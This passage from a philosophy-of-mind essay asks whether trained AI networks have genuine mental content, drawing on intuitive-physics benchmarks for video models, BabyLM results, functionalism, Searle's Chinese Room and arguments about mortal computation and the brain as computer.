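| People | not given | 96.4 | 92.4 |

Bordes and colleagues' percentages date from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the newest systems can do. A later test of V-JEPA 2 using a different method gave nearly the same result. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, trained a classifier on the model's internal representations, and it identified impossible events 57.9 per cent of the time.

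Perhaps the models were trained on the wrong videos. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of footage from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2, while three comparison models, one of them trained on over a million hours of video, scored between 52 and 54. Su and colleagues suggest that children may also learn from how the view changes when they move. That is plausible, but every model did little better than guessing, so the test can't show which training data are best. The footage was also limited. It amounts to about seven weeks of what a child awake for ten hours a day sees, and the recordings began at six months, by which age infants already pass some of these tests.

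Hristov and colleagues also raise a more basic doubt about "surprise". They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, and made it either stop at platform height or keep falling. On average, V-JEPA 2's prediction error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform to land on, apparently because stopping was harder to predict. Testing only the gap would therefore have suggested that the model knew things need support, and testing only the platform would have suggested that it expected balls to fall through solid objects. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes a stricter measure that counts only the error at the time and place of the impossible event.

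Infant experiments have a similar problem, since a baby might look longer at an impossible event only because it contains more movement. Psychologists reduce this problem by first letting infants get used to similar displays, so the infants' advantage over the video models is probably real. But looking times alone can't show whether the infants have an inborn theory of solid objects or five months' experience of them.

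### A hundred million words

The difference in data between children and networks is largest for language. By adolescence, a child has heard on the order of 100 million words, whereas large language models train on trillions. A model trained on ten trillion words gets 100,000 times as many as the child. Nativists can argue that children learn language from so few words because much of what they need is innate.

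The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests what models can learn from about as much language as a child receives. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) describes its two standard tracks, which limit training to 10 million or 100 million words. Many of the tests check whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair that differ in one detail, such as "The keys are lost" and "The keys is lost". *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the first round's winners outscored Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on far more text.

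*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) qualifies these results by reporting that performance rose strongly with training computation and that models still couldn't make effective use of pictures alongside words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the 2025 round, in which the organisers ranked models separately on language tasks and on resemblance to people. The winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, with a method that changed which words to hide as training went on. The rules allowed ten passes through the text and unlimited computation.

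These results weaken the claim that nobody could learn grammar from so few words without inborn grammatical rules. They don't show that models learn as children do. A child can't replay her whole childhood ten times, though she may go over parts of it in memory, and choosing the grammatical sentence of a pair is easier than holding a conversation. But a child has much more than words to learn from, since she also sees what people are talking about and finds out what happens when she asks for things.

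The word limit also doesn't count the contestants' own trial and error. Teams try many designs and enter the ones that learn best from a small amount of text, and later teams build on the winners. An entry's design therefore contains results of this search that aren't in its training text.

### Is pre-training a kind of evolution?

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has compared pre-training with evolution. One use of the comparison is to show why it may be unfair to set a model's trillions of words against a child's hundred million. The child's brain is also the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. If pre-training stands in for that history, then a child's learning should be compared with what a model learns afterwards. Models look much less wasteful by that measure, since a pre-trained model can often use an invented word correctly after reading one definition.

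The comparison between evolution and pre-training fails because they pass on different things. The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so evolution mostly supplied ways of growing and learning. Pre-training sets every weight directly and can store facts that no baby is born knowing, such as the capital of Poland.

Pre-training also differs from evolution, which had no teacher, in that it relies on text by people who already had evolved brains and had spent years learning. In this respect, it is more like an education. A closer counterpart to evolution would be the search for better designs by the BabyLM teams and by engineers generally. Like evolution, that search produces a learner with useful biases and leaves most of the facts to training.

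The difference affects content because natural selection and pre-training preserve different things, even if both are called "evolution". A chick's preference for animal-like motion presumably spread because it brought chicks to a warm hen, whereas a pattern in a pre-trained model persists because it helped predict what someone wrote.

### Does content have to start with something inborn?

A sceptic could argue that machines lack content because they lack inborn knowledge. Some concepts must be learned, since nobody is born with the concept of soy sauce. But she could say that people build learned concepts from a few inborn ones, such as object and agent, and that a system without these has nothing to build them from.

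The networks trained on a chick's view are evidence against this. Their starting weights didn't represent any object, yet they learned representations that tracked one object across different views. A sceptic may still doubt that these states are about the object, because the researchers added the classifier afterwards and nothing used the states to guide action during training. A chick, by contrast, uses its states to stay close to the object. More inborn knowledge wouldn't remove this difference in use. A robot could use its states to guide action without any inborn concept of an object if it learned to recognise its charger in the same way as the networks and kept adjusting its states according to whether it reached the charger.

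She could instead say that content requires only an inborn learning rule or bias. That is much more plausible, but machines have this too. Engineers gave the network the rule that successive images belong together before it received its first image.

The poor scores on IntPhys 2 give the sceptic better evidence, though it's unclear what they show about content. For centuries people believed that heavy things always fall faster than light ones, and their beliefs were still about falling things. The sceptic can reply that some expectations are more basic. A system that didn't expect things to keep existing when out of sight could perhaps represent passing appearances, but not objects. This is a good reply, and it makes object permanence the most important result. On the original IntPhys, the version of V-JEPA that Garrido and colleagues examined in detail averaged 86 per cent on object permanence,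 against 51 for untrained networks. It had evidently learned something like the expectation that objects persist from video, though the IntPhys 2 results suggest that what such models learn may not carry over to more realistic scenes.

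## Whether the mind is software

Suppose a network learned from video that hidden objects still exist, and a robot used that expectation to find its charger. Some sceptics would still deny that the network's states were about anything, because it runs on silicon and not in living tissue. For them, X is the biological substrate itself. The usual reply is that the mind is the software of the brain, so the material matters no more than the brand of a computer. Ned Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, explains what cognitive scientists mean by this slogan. It runs together three claims:

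- what defines a mental state is its causal role, meaning what brings it about and what it does (functionalism);
- the brain literally computes;
- a mind could be lifted off its brain, as an engineer copies a program from one machine to another.

### States defined by what they do

The philosopher Hilary Putnam set out functionalism in 1967, using pain as his example. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, quotes his conditions. Putnam held that being able to feel pain is having the right kind of "functional organization", which a machine table can describe. Such a table lists what a system does in each of its states. Block gives one for a device that counts in threes:

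| State | Response to a 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | says "1" | S2 |
| S2 | says "2" | S3 |
| S3 | says "3" | S1 |

The table defines S2 as whatever state makes the device output "2" and move to S3 when it receives a 1. It doesn't specify what S2 is made of, so a set of cogs could have such a state, and so could a dancer counting a waltz. A functionalist thinks pain is defined in the same way, by a far bigger table.

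Putnam argued mainly that very different animals can share a mental state. If a person and an octopus can both be hungry, hunger can't be one physical state of a human brain, because an octopus's nervous system is built differently. Philosophers call this possibility of the same mental state having different physical bases multiple realisability. Block illustrates it with an AND gate, a device that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Most AND gates are electrical, but his consists of a cat on a leash and three caged mice. If the cat sees two mice released, it strains hard enough to lift the gate between the third mouse and some cheese, but seeing only one released doesn't excite it enough.

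Functionalism holds that having a mind depends on how a system is organised inside, not just on how it behaves. Block imagines programmers who write down a sensible reply, in the style of his Aunt Bubbles, to everything a judge could type in an hour. A machine that looked up these replies would converse as well as his aunt, but he says it would have the intelligence of a jukebox. The machine lacks the right internal organisation.

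Multiple realisability is a good reason not to identify a kind of thought with a kind of tissue, but it doesn't show that every material will do. People can make mousetraps from wood, steel or plastic, but not from a liquid. Whether silicon can play the roles that neurons play is an empirical question.

Functionalists also use "function" differently from Millikan. They usually ask what a state does or would do now, while Millikan asks what earlier states did that explains why this one exists. Block admits in passing that something can be a mousetrap because somebody made it to be one, even if it works badly. That makes history part of the definition, and a functionalist who defines thoughts in the same way holds a view much closer to Millikan's.

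### How a device that handles numerals adds numbers

The claim that the brain computes offers an explanation of how an intelligent system can consist of unintelligent parts. Block gives the example of a machine that computes 3 × 4 by adding 3 to 0 four times. Its adder consists of gates, including an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and a gate that outputs 1 only if its two inputs differ. When the adder receives 1 and 1, the AND gate outputs 1 for the left-hand digit and the other gate outputs 0 for the right-hand digit, giving "10", which is two in binary.

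Both gates respond only to the shapes or voltages that stand for numbers. But these symbols change in the same pattern as the sums, so the device as a whole adds. Block calls this a syntactic engine driving a semantic engine, where syntax is the form of symbols and semantics is their meaning. He suggests that the brain works similarly. For example, a brain symbol for sharks sets off one for danger, and the swimmer stays on the beach. In his account, evolution and learning shaped the brain so that the causal links between its symbols match good reasoning.

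John Searle objected that calling something a computer is too easy. Anyone can label two features of a wall "0" and "1", label a later feature "1", and say that the wall has added 0 and 1. Block answers that a real adder must also be able to add other inputs correctly. If both inputs had been 0, the output would have had to be 0, and nothing about the wall guarantees that.

Block accepts that some freedom of interpretation remains. Take a gate that outputs 4 volts when both inputs are 4 volts, and 7 volts otherwise. If 4 volts counts as 1, it is an AND gate. If 4 volts counts as 0, it is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Physics limits the possible interpretations but doesn't determine which is correct, which is a difficulty for original content. A defender of Millikan could reply that in a brain, the consumer and its history determine the correct interpretation.

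Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher and executive at Google, is among the firmest current defenders of the claim that the brain computes. In Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he says he means this "very literally", and that most of the brain's computing is prediction, as it is in AI systems. He makes the broader claim in *What is Intelligence?* (2025) that "everything alive is a computer". He means that the replication and evolution of living things, through DNA, RNA and proteins, are computational processes, not that living things are digital computers.

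He supports this with an experiment described in an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab. His team started with a few thousand virtual tapes, each holding 64 random bytes. They repeatedly picked two tapes, joined them end to end and ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself. The programming language had only eight instructions. After a few million of these runs, programs that copied themselves had appeared.

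The experiment shows that something like natural selection can start in software without an engineer designing the replicators. By Millikan's definition, code that exists because earlier copies of it succeeded in copying themselves could have a proper function, so something doesn't have to be carbon-based to have a selection history. The experiment isn't evidence that brains are computers, however. And if "computation" is used broadly enough to include a bacterium's chemistry, then being a computer can't be what makes something a thinker.

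### Why the software needs a past

Block thinks the software picture explains intelligence, by which he means the capacity to solve problems, make decisions and so on. He is much more cautious about content, and says the picture has no account of content "that comes along for free".

To separate intelligence from content, Block uses a brain-only version of Swampman, a chance duplicate of your brain. If someone connected it to the right inputs and outputs, it would solve arithmetic problems, so it is arguably intelligent, because intelligence depends on what a system can do. But suppose it goes through the process that in you is the thought that Bernini vandalised the Pantheon. Block concludes, much as Davidson did, that it isn't thinking about Bernini or the Pantheon, because content depends partly on a system's history and no information about either has ever reached this one.

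Block also writes that, on the computational approach, evolution is no more relevant to the nature of the mind than a programmer's intentions are to the nature of a program. That may be true of intelligence, but his own example shows he can't mean that the past in general is irrelevant to what a thought is about.

Some functionalists also try to get content from causal role, as Piantadosi and Hill do from conceptual role. That works for "and", but numerals are harder. Suppose "1" meant two, "2" meant four and "3" meant six. Then "1 + 2 = 3" would mean that two plus four is six, which is true, and one could keep the rest of arithmetic true by adjusting the meanings of the other operations. The numerals would have the same roles inside the head under both readings. Block's functionalist replies that people say "two cats" when they see two cats, not when they see four. This is a good reply,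 but it extends the causal role to things outside the head. So a program, considered only as a list of operations on symbols, doesn't determine what its symbols are about.

### The man in the Chinese Room

Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1980 by a different route. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. He finds each string of characters by its shape, follows the rules and passes other characters out. The people outside take the answers for those of a native speaker, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle later put the argument in steps:

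1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols by their form.
2. Minds have content.
3. Handling symbols by their form isn't enough for content.
4. So running a program isn't enough for having a mind.

The story is meant to support line 3. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part, like a computer's processor, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

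This answer assumes that whatever is true of the system must be true of the man who carries out its steps. Computers give a reason to doubt that. A laptop can emulate an old games console, and the emulated console can crash while the laptop keeps working, so the two have different states although one runs on the other. Searle thought it absurd that the man's head could contain a second mind. That would be odd, but so would a man who had memorised rules for every possible Chinese conversation, and intuitions about such a man are weak evidence.

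According to the robot reply, putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms would connect its symbols to the world. Searle says this concedes his point, because it adds something to the program. He also thinks the addition doesn't help. If the room were inside the robot's head, the cameras' signals would reach the man as additional meaningless symbols, and some of the symbols he sent out would move the robot's arms without his knowing it.

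The answer makes a real concession, but the rest of it is weak. The man doesn't know what the camera records, but no single cell in a bat's auditory system knows anything about water either. If the bat's state is about water, that is because of how the state connects with ponds, drinking and the bat's ancestors. It would be surprising if one part of the system had to understand that connection.

Line 3 is very plausible, and many people who credit machines with content accept it. Coelho Mollo and Millière, for example, hold that content requires causal connections with the world and a history of selection. Searle's story leaves out where the rule book came from and what anyone does with the answers, the facts that matter most on such theories. Searle would rightly say that these facts make no difference to what the man understands, but that rules out content only if content has to be available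 to someone's conscious mind. Searle thought it does, but anyone who disagrees needs a further argument to reach his conclusion.

Searle thought that brains produce minds through their causal powers, much as stomachs digest food. He also placed the Background in the brain. He didn't claim that only neurons could have the right powers, and he never specified which powers were needed. He pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. But a computer simulation of a pocket calculator gives real answers. If content depends on causal connections, use and history, it is more like addition than wetness, though a simulation with no links to the world would still lack all three.

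### Models and what they leave out

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who built computational models of cells in the visual system early in her career, rejects the claim that the brain literally computes. In her book *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), she argues that the brain is too complicated to study without simplifying it, and that neuroscientists shouldn't mistake a useful simplification for what the brain is. *Why the brain is not a computer* (Cooperrider, 2026), an interview with her, covers three ways scientists simplify: drawing analogies, putting things into mathematics, and reducing wholes to their parts.

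A model of a visual cell might treat it as a filter that adds up the light in one patch of the visual field and subtracts the light around it. The model can predict the cell's response to a striped pattern quite well. It leaves out the cell's metabolism, the chemicals around it and much of the activity of neighbouring cells. Whether these things are noise or part of the cell's function depends on what the scientist wants to explain.

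Engineers also simplify when they describe computers, calling both 3.9 and 4.1 volts "4", but they design chips so that these small differences don't affect the answer. Nobody designed the brain that way, so a computational description that fits part of what the brain does doesn't prove that the rest doesn't matter. Chirimuuta's warning is therefore a serious objection to Agüera y Arcas's "very literally".

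The argument is much weaker against the claim that machines have content. Talk of representations in the brain is part of the same computational vocabulary, so a critic who called that whole vocabulary a convenient simplification would have to say the same about the bat's water-state. That would weaken the claim that evolved brains have something machines lack. The critic could instead say that people's thoughts have content whatever the best model of the brain turns out to be, but then the model's failings wouldn't show what produces that content.

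### Tissue that changes as it works

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. One of his reasons is that you can't separate what a brain does from what it is, as you can with a computer.

*Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) makes this point in physical terms. Silicon and copper barely change during years of computing, whereas neural tissue constantly breaks down and rebuilds itself, so its signals and hardware are part of the same process of change. When a neuron fires repeatedly, for instance, the connections it uses can grow stronger, while a processor's adder is the same after a billion sums. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) cites the same idea from Milinkovic and Aru, that in self-organising systems the algorithm is the substrate. They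 mean that molecular events directly affect what the whole system does, so no level of description can be treated as software separate from the rest.

In *The brain is not a computer*, another critic, the philosopher Dorothea Olkowski, traces consciousness to the brainstem and emotion. She also holds that the brain's chemistry is too complex and slow-acting for yes-or-no logic. This counts against a crude picture of neurons as switches, but not against computation in general, since analogue computers work with continuous quantities.

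Seth's conclusion is about consciousness, as thought experiments against functionalism often are. In *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, Pautz and Stoljar quote Block's story of a billion people in China who use radios to act as the brain of an artificial body. Block doubts that this system would have "qualitative states", meaning feelings and sensations, but that is a separate question from whether its states would be about anything.

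How much of Seth's argument applies to content depends on the theory of content. If content requires consciousness, all of it applies. If content requires a living body with needs, as enactivists believe, much of it applies, but the requirement is then self-maintenance, and tissue is just the material that happens to meet it. *Life as Plasmas* itself says that life requires only a continuous flow of energy, not carbon chemistry.

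Very little carries over on theories that explain content by use and history. The turnover of tissue even suggests the opposite. Most of the proteins in a woman's brain today weren't there a year ago, yet she can still remember her childhood kitchen. The memory kept its content while its material changed, so the content can't depend on that particular material. Seth could fairly reply that new protein replaced old protein of the same kind, within a living cell, but this doesn't explain why the kind of material should affect what the memory is about.

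### Coping with what no one can model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have a more mathematical objection. They are materialists, and in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) they call their view compatible with the idea that a computer could in principle simulate a brain. But they claim that nobody will ever get the model such a simulation would need. To describe a brain fully, one would need the equations and the starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings that constantly affect them.

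They add that organisms and their environments are non-ergodic, which means roughly that an average over many cases can differ from what happens in one case over time. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average over many players is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the group's wealth is expected to grow by 5 per cent a round. But a player who starts with £100, wins once and loses once has £90. Over a long run, each player's money changes by a factor of about

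√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95

per round, so nearly everyone goes broke. Landgrebe and Smith infer that a machine trained on past data has no guarantee of doing well later, because the world that produced the data keeps changing.

A learning machine may still succeed without a guarantee, though, and humans also have only the past to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond suitably to new situations without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. They predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines lack it. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 count against this prediction, although Landgrebe and Smith could object, as Dreyfus could, that the games are small and tidy.

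The philosopher Jonathan Simon, in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), reconstructs their main argument like this:

1. No computer can adequately model certain complex systems.
2. People cope.
3. If our brains are computers, we cope only by adequately modelling some of those systems.
4. So our brains are not computers.

"Adequately" means accurately enough for the purpose. Simon grants line 1 for the sake of argument but objects that "cope" is ambiguous. If it means doing as well as someone who had such models, line 2 is false, because nobody knows, for example, whether it will be raining in their street at three o'clock a month from now. If it only means getting by with rules of thumb, such as packing both suntan lotion and an umbrella, line 3 is false, because a computer can follow such rules too.

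Simon makes a similar reply to the argument that no one could emulate a brain. A model can't predict exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but it can simulate a realistic hurricane. Likewise, a computer that could never predict all of Simon's choices might still have human-level intelligence. He compares such a computer to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that couldn't reproduce a human drummer's fine timing but still made music.

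Simon makes the stronger case. He shows that Landgrebe and Smith haven't ruled out that the brain is a computer, though he doesn't prove that it is one or claim to. Their argument also couldn't show that machines lack content. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say that a machine can only partly emulate a mind, as a forecast partly emulates the weather. But having content means being able to be correct or incorrect, and an incomplete model can be either. A forecast of rain for Saturday is wrong if Saturday is dry, and a forecaster who is usually wrong about the distant future is still making claims about it.

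### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

Even if the brain computes, a mind might not be able to run on other hardware. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described how computation can be tied to one device. As Kleiner quotes him, knowledge in an ordinary program is "immortal" because the same weights will run on another copy of the hardware. Hinton contrasted this with learning that exploits the peculiarities of one device. Such computation is "mortal" and "dies with the hardware" because the learned values are useful only for that device.

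Suppose an engineer builds two analogue chips. Each connection multiplies a signal by a stored weight and by a factor that depends on the exact thickness of a wire. For one connection, the factor is 0.8 on chip A and 1.2 on chip B, but nobody has measured either. The task requires a total strength of 0.6. Through trial and error, chip A learns a weight of 0.75, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the engineer copies this weight to chip B, the connection there has a strength of 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9, which is 50% too strong. With millions of such connections, the copied weights would be useless. The engineer could still train chip B from scratch, or train it to reproduce chip A's outputs.

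*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that such chips could save a lot of energy by letting the physics of the device do the computing instead of imitating it digitally. Small manufacturing differences then affect the results, and a learning algorithm can work around them only by fitting the network to its own device. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Alexander Ororbia hopes that machines will come closer to animals if their hardware and software are inseparable and they have goals such as preserving their own organisation.

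Brains are probably like this to a large extent, since no two have the same wiring. That would rule out copying one person's synapses into another's head. It would still be compatible with functionalism, because chips A and B can play the same role once each has learned it, and with the view that brains compute.

Kleiner goes further, arguing that if pain is a computation, no program can carry it out. A program consists of basic instructions, so anything that performs the same computation must be able to carry out those instructions. Some animals feel pain but can't be programmed, so their pain must be a mortal computation. The difficulty is deciding what counts as the same computation. Block's cat and mice perform the AND function but can't run a program, and it would be strange to conclude that no program can perform AND. Kleiner could reply that a laptop and the cat carry out different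 computations with the same results. A functionalist would then answer that pain depends on some broader pattern that an animal and a computer could share. Kleiner leaves open whether an ordinary computer could realise a mortal computation.

A system can also be mortal in Hinton's sense without having anything at stake. Chip A can't pass on its weights, but it doesn't repair itself or do anything to avoid destruction. If a sceptic denies that an ordinary network has states about water, it is hard to see why an uneven wire should change her mind. Content can also be easy to copy and still be genuine. When a teacher tells thirty children that stoats are brown, each child comes to have a belief about stoats.

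### If the brain is not a computer

Millikan can reject the software picture completely. Her account of the bee's dance would be the same if nothing in a bee's head computed anything. Suppose neuroscientists found that bats detect water through chemical processes that no digital circuit could reproduce exactly. The bats' response would still have the same history, so on her theory the bats' state would still be about water.

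The discovery that the brain is not a computer would not affect the case for content in trained networks. That case rests on what training kept and why, on how other parts of the network use a state, and on how that state is connected to the world. It doesn't depend on the network working like a brain. A sceptic who concludes that computers lack content because the brain is not a computer has to assume that only what a brain does can produce content, which is what she set out to show.

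Even if brains turned out to be computers in every detail, it wouldn't follow that any given computer had thoughts about the world. Block's swamp brain, for example, would run exactly the same software as your brain but wouldn't be thinking about Bernini.

The best evidence that content depends on the material a mind is made of would be a case in which changing the material changed what a mental state was about, while the state's connections, use and history stayed the same. Suppose surgeons replace the damaged cells that help a man recognise his sister with an electronic part, which they adjust until he responds to her as he did before. It is hard to believe that he doesn't recognise her. A sceptic can say that the part gets its content from the living brain around it, but would then have to explain how much of the brain could be replaced before the man stopped thinking about his sister,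 and what the remaining cells had been contributing besides their connections.
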